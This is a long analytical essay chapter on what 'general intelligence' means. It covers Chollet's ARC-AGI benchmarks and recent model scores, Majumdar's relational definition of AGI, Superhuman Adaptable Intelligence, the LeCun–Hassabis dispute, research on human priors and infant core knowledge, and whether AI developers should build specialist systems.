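Chollet uses "generality" to mean extreme generalisation over the tasks and domains of human experience, which is a version of the human-breadth definition that concerns learning. He rejects the goal of universality, his word for an ability that extends beyond human tasks. He argues that nobody can measure intelligence without first choosing a scope, and that the value of one scope over another is entirely subjective. He also argues that people would not recognise intelligence in a system whose abilities had no overlap with their own. He opposes Legg and Hutter's attempt to rank all minds on one scale because he thinks human-relevant tasks are the only scope that researchers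 can meaningfully assess "at this time". This is a good practical reason to start with human tasks, but it would be weaker if someone found a way to assess a mind with very different abilities. Chollet accepts that such minds could exist and have value.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills within the chosen scope of tasks, taking account of its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. He uses "priors" for any knowledge or assumptions a system starts with, which is looser than the statistical meaning. Suppose Ana plays a new card game well after 10 rounds and Ben needs 100. Ana seems to be the better learner, unless she grew up playing a similar game.

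Without these controls, developers can raise a system's skill simply by adding training data. Chollet describes a program that stores a good move for a vast number of situations in a video game and, when it meets a new situation, looks up the most similar one. With unlimited training data it could master any such game, but its ability to generalise would never improve. His real example is OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 from the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It beat top human players, but only in a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its opening to the public, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

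Chollet's formal definition of intelligence separates the intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces. For a neural network, the training procedure is the intelligent system and the finished network is the skill program. The definition relies on the mathematics of description length and assumes a fixed universal computer, so the choice of computer matters here too. Chollet wants the definition to be useful for building tests and does not present it as the one true definition of intelligence.

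### How the ARC tests handle priors

Chollet's own test was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, the first of the ARC-AGI series. It relies only on knowledge that people seem to have from birth. He takes the list from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge, which has four parts:

- objects hold together, persist and act on each other only by contact
- some objects are agents that pursue goals
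- small numbers can be compared, added and subtracted
- things have distances, directions, insides and outsides

A fair test should avoid everything else, including language, learned symbols such as arrows, concepts such as "cat", and games such as chess that people may have practised.

The first two versions of ARC-AGI use coloured grids. The solver sees a few grids before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses interactive games, and a solver's score depends on how many actions it needs. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* presents this scoring as an application of Chollet's idea, because each action is a unit of experience with the game.

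Although these rules equalise the knowledge that the puzzles require, test-takers still differ in what they already know. A large language model has learned from huge amounts of text and code, some of it about puzzles and games. Chollet wrote that nobody should use such a test on AI systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. Adults also have more than core knowledge, and many have presumably played video games. But the difference in experience between people and the model is very large, so a model that matches people on ARC has not necessarily matched their efficiency in Chollet's full sense.

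### What people and models score

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public on ARC-AGI-3, without selecting them for skill at puzzles. People have solved every environment, though not every player completes every level. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among only the players who completed it. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the baseline was previously the second-best player's count, and the change slightly raised the scores of both humans and AI.

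The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 still scored below 1% in spring 2026. Scores then rose quickly. The figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and, for the results announced in December, from Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard setup | With the provider's adapter |
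|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes, while the adapter preserves its reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) already described a similar effect for GPT-5.6.

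With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected that people would still need fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games.

People could rank ahead of Astra on the same games under a measure that counts computing, such as Goertzel's efficient version, even though Astra learns from fewer actions. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates that a human brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game. These figures are not strictly comparable, since the first is a price for computing and the second covers only energy.

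On the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, the winning score in the annual competition rose from 24%, reported in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), to 91.25% a year later. Systems in the competition run offline on limited hardware, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes them as purpose-built for the contest. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56% on the one for ARC-AGI-3. When it plays a game, it tests guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected guesses. It learns during the test without any change to the underlying model, but its developers knew what kind of test was coming and designed the whole system around it.

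Faisal mentions a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. A system can evidently solve many of these puzzles without broad knowledge of the world. ARC scores are therefore better evidence of efficient learning on a particular kind of puzzle than of breadth.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Its games cover a small part of that range. ARC Prize notes that the games have deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, unlike much of the real world. It plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

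### AGI as a relation with four blanks

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends on which games the designers include, how much each counts, how they score a game and what memory a player may use. In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) makes all four part of the definition of AGI. He writes AGI(A | 𝒯, μ, Π, B) to mean that agent A is an AGI relative to a set of tasks 𝒯, a distribution μ over them, a performance measure Π and a budget B for resources such as computing, memory and time. In his view, "A is an AGI" is undefined rather than false unless all four are specified.

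To qualify, an agent has to satisfy nine axioms. Five cover breadth, adapting to a task, transferring experience between tasks, combining skills, and robustness. The other four cover autonomy, tool use, accurate confidence and obedience to constraints. The breadth axiom is:

P(Π(τ, A; B) ≥ θ) ≥ 1 − δ

If someone draws a task τ at random from μ, the agent must reach the performance threshold θ with probability at least 1 − δ. If δ is 5%, the agent may fail on one task in twenty.

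Majumdar first proves that the same agent can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another. He takes one task that an agent does well and one that it does badly, and considers distributions made up entirely of one or the other. Requiring good average performance under every distribution doesn't solve this problem, because one of those distributions contains only the agent's worst task. An agent that is perfect at 999 tasks and hopeless at one would fail that requirement because of the one task.

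He also claims that if the agent fails on some task, an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can remove the property. The proof for the breadth axiom adds weight to such a task until the agent fails too often. But the added weight has to exceed δ, so the change can't be arbitrarily small.

Suppose an AI answers a hospital's phones and the axiom lets it fail on a share δ of 5% of calls. It fails only on calls in Finnish, which make up 1% of the total. If Finnish calls rise to 2%, it still passes. It stops passing only when they exceed 5%, a shift of more than four percentage points. In general, an agent that fails on a share f of tasks still passes after any shift up to δ − f. Only an agent that already fails exactly as often as the axiom permits can stop passing after an arbitrarily small shift. The proof of his robustness theorem contains a similar mistake, since it leaves out the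 share of failures that the robustness axiom allows.

Another of his axioms is more fragile than the one he uses. It requires an agent's stated confidence to match its success rate in every band of confidence, however narrow. Suppose the hospital's AI would report exactly 93% confidence only for one unusual request, which it would always get wrong. This doesn't violate the axiom if the request never comes. But if it makes up even one in a million requests, the AI succeeds 0% of the time when it reports 93%, and no longer qualifies. A tiny change in the mix of requests can therefore make the AI fail, but only because the axiom applies to confidence bands that hardly any requests fall into. The AI in this example would still satisfy a version that ignored such bands.

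Majumdar's case is stronger in practice than in the proof. Four percentage points is a small shift. The tasks in a benchmark can easily differ from those in daily use by far more, and then a result on one is weak evidence about performance on the other.

He also argues that no program could correctly decide, for every agent, whether it is an AGI. His argument relies on Rice's theorem, which limits what a program can determine about the behaviour of other programs. The theorem concerns programs that may run forever, whereas his agents have to stay within a budget. His argument doesn't cover the case where there are finitely many tasks, each with a time limit, because a program could in principle run the agent on all of them.

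### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Majumdar leaves the user to decide which tasks count, but Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including Yann LeCun, use usefulness as a criterion in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026). They want the field to drop AGI as its goal, partly because they think human intelligence is specialised. Their alternative, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure it by how fast an agent learns new skills and tasks.

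They reach this proposal by sorting existing definitions along two axes. One separates systems that can already do the tasks from systems that can learn to do them. The other is the scope of the tasks, which may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or the important things humans can do. They group the definitions into three clusters: "adaptive generalists", centered on learning in open environments; "cognitive mirrors", centered on reproducing human abilities; and "economic engines", centered on valuable work. The table below applies the axes to definitions already described and to the one in OpenAI's charter, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

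| Scope | Can learn to do it | Can already do it |
|---|---|---|
| Anything | Voss | Legg and Hutter |
| Anything important | Goldfeder and colleagues | – |
| Anything humans can do | Chollet | Hendrycks and colleagues; Chen and colleagues |
| Important things humans can do | – | Nilsson's employment test; OpenAI's charter |

The map separates two disagreements that people often confuse. Chollet roughly agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues about scope, but they differ over whether learning or present skill matters more. Goertzel's and Majumdar's definitions could go in almost any row, depending on the weights their users choose.

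Goldfeder and colleagues then judge the definitions by whether they are feasible, consistent and possible to assess. They call universal intelligence infeasible, partly because a system that spread finite energy over infinitely many tasks would have almost none for each. But Legg and Hutter don't weight environments equally, so an agent could spend most of its energy on the few that contribute most to the score. Goldfeder and colleagues call human-centred definitions inconsistent because, they argue, a limited range of tasks is not truly general. They take "general" to mean "unlimited", which is not how people normally use the word. A general practitioner, for example, treats only humans.

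SAI has difficulties with the same three tests. Taken literally, it requires a system to exceed humans at any task they can do, including noughts and crosses, which many people already play perfectly. The paper's abstract limits the requirement to important tasks, but in the formal definition only tasks outside the human range have to be useful. A sensible reading would require at least human performance on important tasks.

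Goldfeder and colleagues acknowledge that they do not define utility or say how to decide which tasks are important. They mention economic value and societal agreement as options and consider the choice largely separate from their argument. But the choice affects which systems qualify. A system that could learn to design drugs but not to interpret for deaf patients might do well if tasks were weighted by salary, but badly if the public voted on the weights.

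Measuring learning speed still requires deciding how much each task counts. If one system learns bookkeeping in an hour and welding in ten, and another does the reverse, which one learns faster overall depends on the weight given to each trade. The learning times would also mean little if the first system had already trained on thousands of ledgers. Chollet's definition corrects for such a head start. Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to his, but they describe their metric only in terms of speed.

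### Whether the dispute only moves

None of the four definitions shows that one set of weights is correct, so a sceptic could say with some justification that they just replace an argument about whether a system is general with an argument about which tasks count. A company could choose weights that suit its product, much as Hibbard's reference machine made chess count for almost everything.

But people can often agree about a system without agreeing about the weights. At the campsite, A beats B only if cooking has more than half the weight. One manager may think cooking should get 20% and another 40%, yet both should hire B. An agent better than B at all three tasks would beat it on any weights. Majumdar allows claims about a whole class of distributions, provided the speaker says which class. A forecast that AGI will arrive by a certain year needn't specify a single distribution if the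 forecaster expects a system that would pass on any plausible one. The four definitions are least helpful when two systems have very different strengths, since the result then depends almost entirely on the weights.

A purpose can also determine the weights. An economist who wants to know how much paid work a system could take over can use labour statistics to weight each task by the hours people are paid to do it. A hospital choosing software would use quite different weights. If the economist calls a system general and the hospital doesn't, both may be right, because they are answering different questions. They could still disagree about which weighting should define AGI, but that is a choice between working definitions in Wang's sense.

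People who agree on the tasks and their weights can still disagree about the test conditions. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the same ARC-AGI-3 games with the adapter than in the standard setup. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard setup, which treats all providers alike. But people remember their earlier reasoning without writing notes, so the adapter may be closer to the conditions under which humans played. Majumdar's budget can include such choices, and Goertzel's efficient measure covers some of them.

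A harder problem for all four is that people want general intelligence largely for tasks nobody has thought of yet, which no one can list or weight. The nearest substitute is a procedure for producing tasks, such as having examiners write new ones after training ends, but those tasks would still reflect what the examiners found interesting.

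## Whether human intelligence is general

People writing a test of general intelligence can only include tasks they can think of. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks a similar limit explains why people consider themselves general: they can handle many of the problems they can conceive of, and they never notice the ones they can't conceive of. He made this argument on a podcast in December 2025, and Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, publicly told him he was wrong. Much of their disagreement came from using "general" in different senses, but they also seem to disagree about how much humans can learn.

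### The exchange

LeCun had held this view for years. In a 2022 Facebook post, reproduced in Choe's *AGI vs. Human-Level AI* (2022), he wrote that "there is no such thing as AGI" and that "even humans are specialized". In October 2024, he told an audience at Columbia University that the problems people can imagine are simply "problems we can fathom or imagine", as Currin (2024) reported in *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence*. In Paris in February 2025, he called AGI "kind of a misnomer", according to the transcript in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*.

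In The Information Bottleneck's podcast episode *EP20*, released on 15 December 2025, Yann LeCun said that people use "general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes the central passage.

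Hassabis answered on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He called brains "extremely general". He accepted that any practical, finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns, citing the no-free-lunch theorems. But he argued that, in theory, the architecture of a general system could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He added that human brains and foundation models (large AI models trained on broad data) are approximate Turing machines. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

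LeCun did not accept the correction. In February 2026 he, Goldfeder and two other co-authors replied in the paper that proposed Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. They deny that they confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in all computable environments, and general intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, to mean adapting to any computable task given enough time and resources. They argue that people can do neither.

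### What chess shows

In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with Google's James Manyika, LeCun said that if people had general intelligence, nobody could buy "a $30 gadget that beats you at chess" (LeCun and Manyika, 2026). On the podcast, he attributed people's weakness at chess to the brain's architecture, which explores possible moves slowly and can't hold many of them in memory. Goldfeder and colleagues take Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest player in history, as the limit of human adaptation to chess. They conclude that he is good at chess only by human standards, because it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better than he does.

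The $30 gadget is better evidence than Carlsen's ranking. By most estimates, a brain has vastly more computing power than the gadget, and it does better at nearly everything else. If brains used their power equally well in every domain, they would win at chess too. This is a good reason to think that people are not general in the strong sense. But it does not count against the human-breadth definition, which concerns the range of things people can learn. Carlsen learned chess, and losing to a stronger player does not make him bad at it, just as a better program would not have made Deep Blue bad at chess.

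Hassabis replied that it is amazing people could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. The invention of chess is weaker evidence of general intelligence than it seems, because people invent games that people can learn and enjoy. Chess has a flat board, solid pieces that stay where the players put them, and an opponent with an obvious goal, all of which suit a mind that evolved among objects and rivals.

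The 747 is better evidence that human intelligence is general. The behaviour of air doesn't depend on what people find easy to think about, yet engineers understood it well enough to fly. However, they relied on centuries of written science and a large workforce, so the aeroplane shows what humanity can learn collectively, which is more than any one brain can.

### Moravec's paradox

LeCun also argued that computers have been able to do calculus for decades, while robots still can't do what any cat can. This is an instance of Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) describes the paradox as the observation that tasks trivial for living things can be remarkably hard for machines, and vice versa. LeCun reminded Manyika that people once made careers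 out of filling in tables of logarithms, and that science-fiction writers tested a robot's intelligence by asking it to solve an integral.

Goldfeder and colleagues attribute the paradox to evolution. The skills people find most natural are the ones their ancestors needed to survive, which need not be the simplest. Crossing a cluttered room feels easier than playing chess, although it may well take more computation. If so, when people feel that they can do all the basic things, their sense of what is basic comes partly from evolution.

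The paradox is good evidence that human abilities are uneven and that people are poor judges of how uneven they are. It is weaker evidence about what people can learn, since they can learn calculus. The paradox also depends partly on the state of engineering, because a task that engineers have not yet mastered may turn out to be easier than it seemed. Visual perception is still a weak point for the best models, but they got nearly all of *Humanity's First Exam* right on a single try.

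### The tasks no brain can do

LeCun has also tried to show with numbers how much people miss. If the eyes send the brain a million signals, each either on or off, there are N = 2¹˒⁰⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns. A visual task such as spotting a cat sorts the patterns into two groups, and there are 2ᴺ ways to sort them. The brain can carry out only a minute fraction of these. Goldfeder and colleagues make the same argument about problems of all kinds, and say that people feel general because "we can't perceive our blind spots".

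The arithmetic is right, but it applies to every physical system. If a brain could store 10¹⁵ bits, it could distinguish at most 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ such tasks. A computer that stored one bit in every atom of the observable universe would raise the exponent to about 10⁸⁰. The exponent needed to cover every task is N, a number with more than 300,000 digits. The argument therefore shows that no physical system is general in the most literal sense, but it doesn't show that people are narrow compared with other possible minds.

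Almost all of the missing tasks are also patternless. LeCun himself told Manyika that on any measure of complexity almost everything is random. There are certainly some *simple* tasks that people cannot do, and it would be more informative to know how many. For example, people can see at a glance whether a million black and white dots in a square form a face, but nobody can see whether the number of black dots is odd or even. A one-line program can work that out almost at once.

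### Brains as Turing machines

A person could still find the answer by ticking off the dots one at a time, and Hassabis's theoretical argument relies on this kind of ability. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to fixed rules. A universal Turing machine can carry out any other Turing machine's procedure, given a description of it. A patient person with unlimited paper could do the same by hand, and so could in principle compute anything a computer can.

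In practice, counting a million dots at one per second takes eleven and a half days without sleep. Someone who misjudges one dot in ten thousand will make about a hundred mistakes, which leaves the final answer no better than a coin toss. Checking small blocks repeatedly would fix this but take even longer. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that brains are even approximately universal in Turing's sense. Even if they are, people have finite memory, time and attention, so they can handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

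Universality in this sense is also a weak requirement. A home computer from the 1980s would meet it if someone gave it unlimited memory, but it would learn nothing on its own. So universality alone can't be what makes people more general than a home computer. A better candidate is their ability to find a suitable procedure when nobody has supplied one.

Hassabis claimed that a general system could *learn* anything computable, which is a stronger claim than that it could run any program. His claim conflicts with Legg's proof that every program for predicting sequences fails on some computable sequence, even with unlimited resources. If brains and foundation models are approximately Turing machines, the same limit applies to them. A teacher could tell a person the rule behind such a sequence, but then the person would be following a rule that someone else had found.

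This matters little in daily life, because the sequence that defeats a particular brain would normally be extremely complicated. Generating it would involve simulating that brain. But Hassabis's claim was about what is possible in theory, and as worded it is too strong. He could instead claim that people can learn some of almost any subject they have come across, though often slowly. That is much more plausible, but it has to be supported by observation rather than by the theory of computation.

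### A video game without the usual clues

Researchers can test how much human learning depends on prior assumptions by making those assumptions useless. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink creature, picks up a key and takes it to a door. They then changed how the game looked but kept the same layout, reward and shortest route.

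The researchers recruited 120 people online for each version of the game and let each person play only once. Players knew to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but nobody told them the goal.

| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders needed an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain blocks replaced the objects and ladders | 4.3 | 11.1 |
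| Empty space looked like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects had misleading looks, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space was disguised and no platforms or ladders looked alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Blocks of colour everywhere hid which ones were objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the visual clues about objects disappeared at once | 20 | 40 |

Reversing the arrow keys, or rotating the game so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about three minutes. When plain blocks replaced the objects, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key before the door. Nearly everyone did in the original game, presumably because they already knew what keys are for.

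The assumptions that mattered most were broad. Players did worse when they could not tell which things were distinct objects, or could not expect similar-looking things to behave alike, than when they simply could not recognize a ladder. Both assumptions are useful far beyond video games.

People also kept a large advantage over a learning program that started without such knowledge. In a simpler game, players needed about 3,000 key presses with familiar pictures and 6,500 without them, while the program needed about four million either way. Even without familiar pictures, people could still rely on other knowledge, such as the fact that things fall and games have goals.

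The changes might have made the game harder to see as well as less familiar. To check, Dubey and colleagues ran the learning program on altered versions of the simpler game. Most changes did not significantly affect its performance. It needed nearly twice as many actions when similar things no longer looked alike, which the researchers attribute to an assumption about visual similarity built into its neural network. This check is useful but incomplete, because a program that reads exact pixel values may cope with clutter that would confuse a person.

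The longest average time is also uncertain. Many people quit the version without the visual clues, even though the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, so the average may reflect unusually persistent players. Because the players were adults, the experiment also cannot separate what they had inherited through evolution from what they had learned, perhaps from other games.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another game, Dubey and colleagues showed 30 people a robot and a princess, and hid rewards in the empty space around them. The players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

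### What infants bring to learning

In *Core systems in human cognition*, the developmental psychologists Kinzler and Spelke (2007) set out the theory of core knowledge that Chollet relied on for his ARC puzzles. They suggest adding a fifth system, for social partners, to the original four. They describe the systems as domain-specific, so if they are right, people start out with domain biases.

Infants can't describe what they expect, so researchers measure where they look. *Individual differences in the learning potential of human beings* explains the usual method, in which an experimenter shows an infant one scene until the infant loses interest, then changes it in one respect. If the infant looks for longer, it has probably noticed the difference. Researchers using this method have found that infants react when one solid object seems to pass through another. According to *A cross-cultural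 investigation of people's intuitive beliefs about the origins of cognition*, babies only a few hours old prefer to look at a group of objects that matches a series of sounds in number.

Other species have similar abilities. Garrido and colleagues cite evidence of intuitive physics in primates, crows and their relatives, marine mammals and chicks. Core knowledge therefore can't by itself explain why people learn so much more than other animals. In a 2008 lecture, *Core Knowledge and Cognitive Development*, Spelke reasoned that people do mathematics and science by putting older capacities to new uses, because both are only about 2,500 years old, too recent for people to have evolved a capacity specifically for them. On this view, human learning starts from a few domains but can extend well beyond them.

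It is less clear that all the early assumptions are innate. This matters here because a child who learned from experience that objects persist might have learned something else in a world where they didn't, which might have been harder for a child born with the assumption. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports experiments on chicks that had never seen a real object and had each grown up with a single virtual one. Chicks could learn to recognise objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects, so this ability depended on what they had seen.

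Garrido and colleagues, who include LeCun, tested whether a machine could learn intuitive physics without core knowledge. They trained a model called V-JEPA on ordinary videos to predict a learned, abstract representation of hidden parts rather than their pixels. They then showed it pairs of videos, one physically possible and one impossible. In the impossible video, for example, a ball might roll behind a screen and never reappear. They counted the model as correct if its prediction error was larger for the impossible video.

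V-JEPA was right 98% of the time on one set of videos, 66% on a second and 62% on a third. Guessing would give about 50% on each. Even a version trained on only 128 hours of video did better than chance on the first set. But in tests of individual principles, V-JEPA did not do significantly better than untrained networks on colour constancy, solidity or collisions. The experiment is good evidence that a learner can acquire *some* intuitive physics without starting from rules about objects. It does not show that infants learn it this way, and V-JEPA's design contains biases of its own.

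LeCun told Manyika that infants learn about gravity at around eight months, partly by throwing toys off their highchairs. This is in tension with his emphasis on how specialised human intelligence is, because the less knowledge evolution supplied, the more people must have learned, and the more flexible their learning must be. He could reply that the brain's architecture still determines what it learns easily.

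### Biases that suit this world

Dileep George, who worked on brain-inspired AI at the company Vicarious, took a position between LeCun's and Hassabis's well before their exchange. In *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?*, George (2017) argued that evolution found, by trial and error, a set of assumptions that work well for learning in this world and are specific enough for people to learn quickly but general enough for people to be versatile. He suggested that the many different tasks people can do may have underlying similarities, which would explain how one brain can do them all.

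He also thought some of these assumptions were built into the materials evolution worked with. These were proteins and cells, which already obeyed the physics of the world where the organisms had to survive. A computer program that tried to evolve intelligence without any assumptions would lack this advantage.

George described human brains as general within limits. He distinguished this from what he called artificial universal intelligence, which he compared to a perpetual motion machine because it would need infinite data or computing power. Hassabis later made much the same distinction, but George did not base his on Turing machines. George regarded the limits of human generality as a subject for research, and wanted to know which come from the brain's hardware and which from how it learns.

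Dubey and colleagues' results fit this account well. Players relied heavily on their assumptions, but the most valuable ones would help with almost anything that involves objects. If George is right, whether humans are general depends partly on how many of the problems worth solving share the structure that human brains expect. The million dots are simple but lack that structure.

### Whether a comprehensible world shows that people are general

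Some contributors to online forums about AI safety hold that people are fully general, apart from limits on memory and speed. One argues that if human minds had gaps, octopuses would often carry out series of actions that helped them for reasons no human could work out, and physics would be full of processes that nobody could model. Because people see neither, the contributor concludes that they can probably model anything that can be modelled.

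People can sometimes notice what they cannot grasp, although LeCun's remarks about blind spots might suggest otherwise. They could see that an octopus kept succeeding even if they didn't understand how, just as someone who can't follow chess can see who wins. The lack of such unexplained successes is therefore some evidence that people understand a great deal.

It is much weaker evidence that people could understand everything. A short computer program can produce a string of digits that looks random to everyone who examines it. If a natural process did the same, scientists might record its output as noise. LeCun told Manyika that science works by choosing descriptions that leave out whatever people can't predict, as when physicists ignore the positions of individual gas molecules and speak of heat. Describing the world this way makes it look more comprehensible than it is.

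Understanding octopuses also clearly falls short of understanding everything. Another contributor replied that people may be smarter than octopuses without having reached any upper limit on intelligence. And we can't tell from a problem being unsolved whether people will solve it next year or never.

### The verbal dispute and the factual one

LeCun and Hassabis agree about more than their language suggests. Both accept that:

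- any finite learner has to specialise to some degree
- computers can play chess far better than people
- people have learned a remarkable range of things, many of which their ancestors never needed
- machines can in principle match people in every domain

LeCun told Manyika that he had "no question" about the last of these, and added that "it's the word general that I just don't agree with". A commenter in the discussion *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* noted that LeCun also expects machines to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which would meet most people's definition of AGI. Many writers use "general" more loosely than LeCun does. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on AI and games, calls human intelligence general because it lets people cook, read, argue, do mathematics and enjoy a film.

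Others share LeCun's objection. In a published exchange about the future of deep learning, Pinker calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless, apart from the general factor in mental test scores. Majumdar argues that humans satisfy no formal notion of generality, and that "human-level" is a sociological comparison. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people who call humans general define the word in human terms and then hold up humanity as the best example. This criticism is fair when someone uses the human-breadth definition to prove that humans are general, because the definition already assumes it. But people can also call humans general because humans learn a wider range of things than chimpanzees do, and that reasoning isn't circular.

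Fixing the meaning of "general" resolves most of the dispute. Humans meet the human-breadth definition because they are its standard. They aren't general in the strong sense, and Hassabis comes close to admitting this in his concession about specialisation. If he is right that human brains are approximate Turing machines, humans also can't learn everything computable, even with unlimited resources.

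Hassabis and LeCun also disagree about how soon AI will match people, but this is largely a separate question, since someone could agree with LeCun that human intelligence is specialised and still expect machines to match its range next year. Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, while LeCun says current AI isn't intelligent.

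The remaining factual question is how quickly human learning deteriorates as tasks become less like the ones people evolved to handle. Goldfeder and colleagues say that people are "simply incapable" of adapting at a high level to many tasks outside that range. Hassabis's position suggests a gentler decline, in which people keep improving if they have enough time and paper. To compare the two views, researchers could give volunteers several months to learn four-dimensional mazes, or sequences produced by short programs unrelated to everyday life, and let them keep notes. If Goldfeder and colleagues are right, most volunteers should stop improving well below the level of a cheap specialised program. The study by Dubey and colleagues can't settle the question because it gave people half an hour at most and left much of their knowledge intact.

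AI may provide another test by discovering simple laws that people missed. If people could learn to use each law once someone had explained it, their blind spots would mostly be failures to look in the right place. LeCun's view would gain support if everyone who studied one of these laws failed to understand it. To show that they understood a law, people would have to use it to predict something new without the machine's help, because a person can check the machine's derivation line by line without any idea of what the law means.

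## What the need for bias implies for AI systems

LeCun and his co-authors think that human intelligence is specialised and that AI developers should build specialists too. Others go further and conclude from the need for bias that powerful general AI is impossible, so nobody has to fear it. Both conclusions depend on how much a system loses at each task by being able to do many. The no-free-lunch theorems can't settle this, because almost all the problems they average over are noise.

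### The argument for specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues say that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that "folds our laundry". They reason that resources are limited, so a developer who uses computing power on one task can't use it on another. A system that concentrates on a narrow task can therefore usually improve at it more than one that must also cover unrelated tasks. They find the same trade-off in biology, where an organism that can live in several environments never has the ideal traits for any of them.

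Goldfeder and colleagues also point to interference between tasks. Training adjusts the numbers inside a neural network, and an adjustment that helps with one task can make the network worse at another, an effect known as negative transfer. They accept that learning one task can instead improve performance on another when the tasks share an underlying structure.

Their main example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its developers chose both the training and the network's design for that one problem, and it set a new standard of accuracy. Goldfeder and colleagues expect that an AI that also had to fold laundry would be worse at predicting protein shapes, unless it contained a specialised part for that task.

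Some large models do contain specialised parts. They consist of many smaller networks and a router that learns to send each piece of input to a few of them. Goldfeder and colleagues regard this design as an acknowledgement that uniform generality doesn't work. But the router chooses again for each piece, and nothing requires the parts to correspond to subjects such as law or biology. The design also saves computing, because most of the model stays idle at any moment. If a generalist that matches the best specialist is treated as a bundle of specialists, no result could count against the claim that specialists outperform generalists.

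The argument from limited resources is strongest when two systems have the same budget and their tasks have little in common. Suppose a hotel chain wants an AI to answer guests in ten languages. If learning about hotels takes 60 units of training and each language takes another 10, ten separate systems would need 700 units, while one system for all ten languages would need 160. A developer who used all 160 units on Korean could probably build a better Korean system. But a developer with 700 units for all ten languages could give the single system over four times what it needs. Specialized systems may therefore perform better when each system has the same budget, but worse when one budget has to cover the whole set of tasks.

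### The bitter lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton (2019), a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, drew a seemingly opposite conclusion from 70 years of AI research. He argued that general methods that exploit computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of a subject. Building in knowledge helps at first, but computing keeps getting cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake the rest.

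Sutton takes his examples from chess, Go and speech recognition, among other fields. Many researchers tried to give chess programs a human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when Deep Blue beat the world champion mainly by searching enormous numbers of moves. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. Sutton concluded that developers should build in only methods for discovering things, and leave out what people have already discovered about space, objects or symmetry.

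Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton but deny that this counts against specialized systems. As computing power grows, they say, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still benefit from concentrating on proteins. Sutton's own examples support this reply. Deep Blue, for example, used search, a general method, but could only play chess.

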